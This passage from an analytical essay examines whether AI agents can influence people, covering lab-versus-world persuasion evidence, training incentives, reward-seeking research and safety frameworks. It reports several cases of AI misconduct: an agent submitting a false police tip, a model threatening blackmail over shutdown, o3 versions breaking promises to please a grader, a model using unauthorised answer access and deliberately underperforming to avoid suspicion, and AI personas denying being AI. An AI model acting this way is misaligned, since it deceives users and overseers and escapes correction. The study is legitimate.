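Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a false tip to a police website for no apparent purpose. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and the model filled in its form to say it might have information about a case. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic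 told them in October. Anthropic attributes most such incidents to what it calls persistence, where a model works around a restriction when it should stop. Persistence would help a model influence people over time, but in this case the model was completing a form, not trying to change anybody's mind.

According to O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, Anthropic found in testing that its models sometimes tried to contact the police when a user asked for something that might be illegal. In one set of experiments, Claude threatened to blackmail a user who planned to turn it off. The article reports no known case of either outside research.

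Claudius, the Claude agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office, dealt with people for weeks, and they often outwitted it. When an employee complained about theft, Claudius proposed hiring that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the shop's chief executive, Claudius came to treat an employee as the elected chief executive, and the people supervising the project had to take back control. Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it easy to influence, which weakened it as a negotiator.

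Agents can also affect what people do without talking to them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part with a $100 budget each, and that Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade. The agents then bargained with one another without asking for approval and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met to hand over the goods.

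Some employees had the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as their agent, and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Those with Haiku got worse deals and did not seem to notice. They had delegated a decision and then carried out the result without being persuaded of anything, as the analysts did when they let Claude Code choose their statistical methods.

### Weaker in the world than in the laboratory

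These cases are modest next to the experiments in which chat assistants beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers in a single conversation. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, tries to reconcile these findings. Linch's best guess is that AI's skill at persuasion is somewhere between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat in a negotiation.

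The estimate covers one-to-one argument, persuading the public, holding attention, building relationships and deceiving people. Linch accepts that the experiments suggest a higher level, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside them. Linch describes this as an overall impression held with moderate uncertainty.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, concludes that in experiments, AI-written content can be as effective as human-written content at changing people's beliefs. It finds that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. It also warns that agents are riskier in general because they act with less human oversight, which leaves people less time to intervene.

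A covert experiment on Reddit is the main evidence that AI's ability to persuade carries over to real-world settings. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview from anonymous accounts, and abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch reports that the AI ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's real users at changing minds. In different comments, the AI falsely claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

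OpenAI had paid people to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote on similar material, and placed it at about the 78th percentile. If persuasive ability follows a bell curve, that is 0.8 standard deviations above the average, while the live result, at the 98th percentile, is 2.1 above. Linch takes this gap as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what a model can do, partly because researchers may not let it lie.

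In one condition, the Zurich researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on past comments that had changed someone's mind. Its comments succeeded about half as often as those of models given only instructions. This result agrees with the British finding that copying successful conversations adds little, and suggests that the AI's success came from general ability.

The forum suits this ability because its users go there to be argued with, and the AI did not need to earn their attention. The false identities may have helped the AI earn trust, though the results do not show how much.

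Other reports describe chatbots that influenced people without being instructed to. Obozrevatel describes a lawsuit by the parents of a 31-year-old woman in the United States who died after reducing her epilepsy medicine. They allege that ChatGPT supported her decision, drew up a schedule for cutting the doses and told her that worrying symptoms were not dangerous. If that is accurate, a chat assistant contributed to a much more dangerous action than any experiment has tested. By this account, the woman had already begun to want the change, and the chatbot agreed with her. Such agreement, which became more common in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, can do great harm even if the chatbot has little ability to change minds.

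### Attention, access and trust

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that reaching people is harder than persuading them. Experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to get their attention first, and most people ignore most messages. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI would cost $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Running the chatbot costs very little, so if conversation were the main expense, AI would save much more than a quarter to a half.

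A tool-using agent could partly overcome this limit by being persistent. It could write to thousands of people, follow up at the right moment and drop those who do not reply, as the scam compounds already do with human labour. But strangers and their software guard against unwanted messages, and an agent that sends more of them will meet more filters.

An agent that already works for someone can influence them more easily. Claude Code did not have to persuade the analysts to talk to it, since they needed it to do the job. They also had reason to trust it, because it was competent at the parts they could check. Beth Barnes expected an assistant bot to earn people's trust in the same way. Longer use would probably strengthen both advantages, unless the user noticed the agent making mistakes.

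*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends the argument to much stronger systems. Such a system could influence a person's close allies and most of the information that person sees, so refusing to talk to it would offer little protection. No AI system has this much access today, and one would need it before people's attention stopped limiting its influence.

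So far, agents have had few chances to influence people in this way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that nearly half of agents' tool calls through its public API are for software engineering. Sales and customer service each account for a few per cent at most. The data come from early 2026, and adoption can change quickly. The small number of known cases may partly reflect what people had used agents for by then.

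### Effects that fade

In the debater experiments, most of the AI's persuasive effect had gone after five to ten months. Linch mentions a more durable result from 2024. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used conversations with GPT-4 to reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Facts that answer a person's own reasons for a belief may last longer than general arguments about a policy, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

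An agent that stays in touch could counteract fading by repeating itself. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives for a month. If the agent talks to that person once a month, and each conversation adds its full 10 points, the total approaches

10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

just after each conversation, and about 6.7 points just before the next one. With weekly conversations the total would be higher still. However, the assumption that every conversation adds its full 10 points is generous, since the person will already have heard the best arguments and may tire of them. A skilled persuader would need new material or a different kind of appeal, and learning which one to use is where feedback from the same person would help.

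For some purposes, it hardly matters if influence fades. A scammer needs the victim's trust only until the money arrives, and an analyst's report still exists even if the analyst later has doubts.

### Hidden abilities and hidden use

Laboratory results would be too low if testers have not brought out everything a model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Researchers cannot ethically let a model threaten people, invent a tragic past or pursue them for months. The models they test are also often a year or more old by the time the results come out. More time and better tools would bring out some of the missing ability, as the software in the romance study did. Practice on people's reactions might bring out more, especially for tactics that nobody thinks to put in a prompt.

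But weak elicitation cannot explain why less influence is observed in the world than in experiments. If models are even stronger than the tests suggest, the gap is wider. The explanation must be either that nobody is using the ability at scale or that nobody is detecting its use.

AI could quite plausibly be used for fraud without being detected. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, and three widely used moderation tools correctly identified none of them. The tools flagged some dialogues, but always for an innocent remark. In a separate test, the researchers had three leading models play the human persona and asked each one five different questions about whether it was AI, 20 times per question. The models never admitted it in any of the 300 answers.

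The volunteers did no better. A few had doubts during the week, mostly because their partner knew so much, but nearly all accepted its explanations. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 could tell which. People who are never told would have little reason to reconsider.

Influence through work would be harder to detect than fraud, because it leaves no victim to complain. Obozrevatel reports a warning from the analyst study that teams using models with the same preferences could reach conclusions that only look independent. An agent that works longer and on more of a project would make this influence even harder to detect, because its user would review a smaller share of its choices.

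Hidden use is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. If AI could reliably get people to change their votes or buy expensive products, campaigns and companies would have strong reasons to use it openly, and competitors would notice the results. Small effects spread over many people are much easier to miss.

### What experiments leave out

Most persuasion experiments measure the average effect on paid volunteers. Using volunteers can overstate influence, because they read every message and have little to lose by agreeing. Averaging can understate influence that depends on finding unusually receptive people. Suppose one person in 1,000 would send money to a patient stranger. An experiment with 1,000 participants has a 37% chance of including no such person, and even if it includes one, the average hardly changes. An agent that approached 100,000 people could find about 100 such people.

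Selecting people in this way means contacting many, remembering them and giving up on most, which an agent built on a chat assistant can already do. The agent could reach the right people without being more persuasive than the assistant. It would need to be more persuasive to influence a person who is alert, has something to lose and can stop replying. No published experiment has yet followed an AI's exchanges with such a person for months.

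## Does current training teach models to influence people?

Which kind of system first becomes strong at influencing people also depends on what companies build. An interactive learner gets practice with people only if its developer includes people, or simulations of them, in its training. Most of the practice that leading developers describe consists of computer tasks whose results a program can check.

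### Practice on checkable tasks

OpenAI (2025) called its reasoning models "STEM-focused" in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-4.5. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this focus furthest with R1-Zero, a research model from January 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning 101*, an online guide, DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning with no human demonstrations, and its only reward came from a program that checked answers in mathematics and code. R1-Zero still learned to reason at length and to reconsider its own steps.

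*From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university teaching page, sets out a typical recipe. Developers collect 100,000 or more problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. The model attempts each problem 16 to 64 times and gets a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

weight = (r − μ) / σ

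Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards across the attempts. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. These weights replace the return in the policy gradient formula.

One pass through such a collection produces 1.6 to 6.4 million graded attempts. The same number of ten-minute conversations at Barnes's wage would cost roughly $5 million to $21 million, which a large developer could afford. A checker's larger advantage is that it grades an attempt in seconds and always gives the same attempt the same grade.

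Developers publish little about how they divide training between kinds of task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, that laboratories "train models extensively on coding". The improvements that developers advertise in new models are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, with examples such as large software migrations and open problems in the physics of black holes. Testers also found that the models communicate more clearly, which would help them persuade, but writing clearly is very different from being able to change a particular person's mind.

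When a model's reward comes from unit tests, short programs that check whether code works, the model cannot raise its reward by influencing people. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, this training gives the model no control incentive over people, because no path runs from its decision through a person to its reward. The training does teach the model to plan, recover from errors and keep going, all of which sustained influence requires. The argument that interaction teaches influence therefore applies only partly to today's agents, which have practised pursuing a goal over many steps but have had much less practice at noticing when someone is losing patience.

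Even so, the analysts who worked with Claude Code mostly adopted its preferences, so a coding agent can influence people without much practice of this kind.

### Commercial reasons to train on people

Companies that provide customer service, sales or companionship measure success by settled complaints, purchases and returning users, all of which depend on what people do. Developers have already trained Meituan's sales agent and the mental health chatbot Ash for such results.

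General assistants also learn from their users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which of several models should answer a message. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. The router could learn which model's style keeps people from switching away, but it can't discover new arguments because it doesn't write the responses.

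User data can also enter training as text. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, lists information that users provide or generate among the sources of its training data. If that includes conversation logs, they contain an earlier model's words followed by a real person's reply. A text predictor trained on such logs would see how people respond to words much like its own, although it would get no reward for any particular response. The distinction between learning from text and learning from interaction is therefore less clear for a model whose developer has hundreds of millions of users than it was for GPT-3.

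Release decisions can favour models for their effects beyond a single reply. *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 kept people in conversations longer and that users who tested it came back more often. It also reports that OpenAI's safety team flagged the update as excessively sycophantic before release. The essay's author drafted it with AI help, and it is a weaker source than OpenAI's own account, which says the warning came from expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. If OpenAI counted returning users in the update's favour, it was selecting a model for its effects over days, even though each click had rewarded a single reply. Krueger and colleagues showed in simulations that this kind of selection can bring out an incentive to change users.

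Longer tasks that involve other parties have so far appeared mainly in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 did best at its high effort setting, not its maximum. A developer could easily turn this kind of test into training, because a program keeps the accounts and profit can serve as the reward.

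A program can check the results of some tasks that involve people. It can check whether a customer bought something or closed a complaint as easily as it can check a sum. Once developers run out of useful mathematics and coding tasks, these are an obvious source of more.

### From pleasing a grader to influencing people

Training on code might also teach influence indirectly, because a model may learn to work out what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking when the model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training followed the grader instead of the user.

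Such behaviour is hard to detect, because a model that serves its grader acts like one that serves its developer whenever grader and developer favour the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about those preferences. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents never described how AI systems behave, so neither copy could simply imitate a character. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

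Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated the experiment on versions saved early and late in one long reinforcement learning run for o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
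|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. Each rate is based on about 300 trials, so chance probably doesn't explain the results.

The researchers saw a similar trend in coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tests. As the run went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste over that of users or leadership. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. The strength of the trend varied from test to test.

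This study does not measure manipulation of people. The model wronged its supervisor by breaking a promise, but it did not try to change anybody's mind. The nearest case that Højmark and colleagues mention comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was a form of deception, since the model was trying to influence what a possible human checker would think, but a single incident cannot show how common such behaviour is.

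Højmark and colleagues also warn that reward-seeking can depend on context. A chat model trained on ratings may attend to what earns reward mostly in conversation, and a model trained on checkable code mostly when programming. By that reasoning, a coding agent that learns to attend to unit tests won't necessarily attend to people's feelings. Training on customers' purchases would be more likely to teach attention to feelings directly.

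*Physics of RL*, a forum post, proposes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning is more varied. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts. If they are split evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in at most 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 100. A strategy that works everywhere, as seeking reward might, can be reinforced in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

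The post explores the hypothesis with a toy mathematical model of reward-seeking, not of manipulating people. In this model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if the AI rarely reasons that way at the start. For each tenfold drop in the starting probability of that reasoning, the variety needed to make it dominant grows by a roughly constant factor.

These results are relevant to influence only if influencing people is a strategy that works across environments. It isn't while most environments contain only a computer, but it could become one if developers add environments with customers, colleagues, negotiators and human reviewers, because being convincing would help in all of them.

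Influence might also spread without being useful to the model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that earn no reward but tend to accompany behaviour that does. In a simple simulated learner, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common during training, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that never appeared in any action could not change. The paper also uses small language models to test the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates such changes to covariance.

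A confident tone could plausibly spread this way. As an invented example, suppose 20% of a model's attempts at coding tasks end with a very confident summary. These attempts pass the tests 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, because the model tends to sound confident when its code is good. If each round of training made attempts more common in proportion to their success, the share with confident summaries would rise to about 23% after one round and 61% after ten, even though the tests check only the code. Users who read the summaries might believe them more than they should. But a tone acquired like this would be a habit that the model could not adapt to each user.

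### Company thresholds and the law

Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that its new tests included human participants.

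In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still described the level as exploratory. It published version 3.1 of the framework the following month (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). The *Frontier Safety Framework* places harmful manipulation under misuse, beside cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and covers stealth and situational awareness in a separate part on misalignment. The company is evidently more worried about people using a model to manipulate others than about a model learning manipulation from its users' clicks. A strong enough model might reach the threshold however it was trained, but the threshold applies to ability and does not forbid any type of training.

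By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harms and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It planned to handle persuasion through rules for its models and products, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. That same month, OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which suggests that a model can influence users harmfully while staying far below a threshold for catastrophe.

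Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI systems that apply subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

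Of Carroll and colleagues' four criteria, the law requires harm but not intent, since a distorting effect is enough. A company therefore could not excuse a chatbot that had learned its tactics from engagement data by saying that nobody planned them. Because the harm must be significant, the ban does not cover most of the persuasion in the experiments, including small shifts of opinion and gifts of a few pence. The ban also gives companies no reason to avoid training on people's reactions, so long as the resulting product stays within these limits.

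### What developers test

Anthropic tests for something close to Google's misuse case. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary, describes the test, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. The model gets tools for a simulated social media platform that has moderators and opponents who push back, and it must run a whole campaign by itself. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. To measure ability, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests.

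Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported that the helpful-only version fell well below the capability needed to run an autonomous influence operation. The fully trained model refused the task. In September, the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Mythos belongs to a more capable line of models than Opus, so the difference between the two results does not measure two months of progress. Anthropic cautions that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

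*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the November system card for Mythos 5.2 covers influence campaigns. Mowshowitz finds no meaningful change in how the card describes the model's training. Outsiders therefore learn little from such reports about whether newer models practise more on people.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also covers manipulation, as one of four risk domains. The company says its testing of Gemini 3 Pro is based on the evaluations in its experiment with 10,101 people.

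*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful things such as radicalisation when asked, but did not measure whether the arguments would have worked. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak, even though its developer had just added a manipulation threshold.

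The results on willingness are harder to interpret because models are sometimes aware of being tested. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates which way this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that has learned to please graders might behave well because it thinks it is being tested. These audits covered behaviour in general. The concern with the influence-campaign test is different, because a model could in principle perform below its ability.

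None of these tests compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's comparison of helpful-only and fully trained models shows how safety training affects refusals, but both versions have presumably had the same coding practice. Developers save versions of a model throughout a training run, so they could test each one in the same conversations with real people. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied would be a natural choice, since Moore and colleagues found the released model persuasive with human targets. If later versions persuaded people better after practising mainly on checkable problems, that would be direct evidence that skill gained on computers carries over to influencing people.
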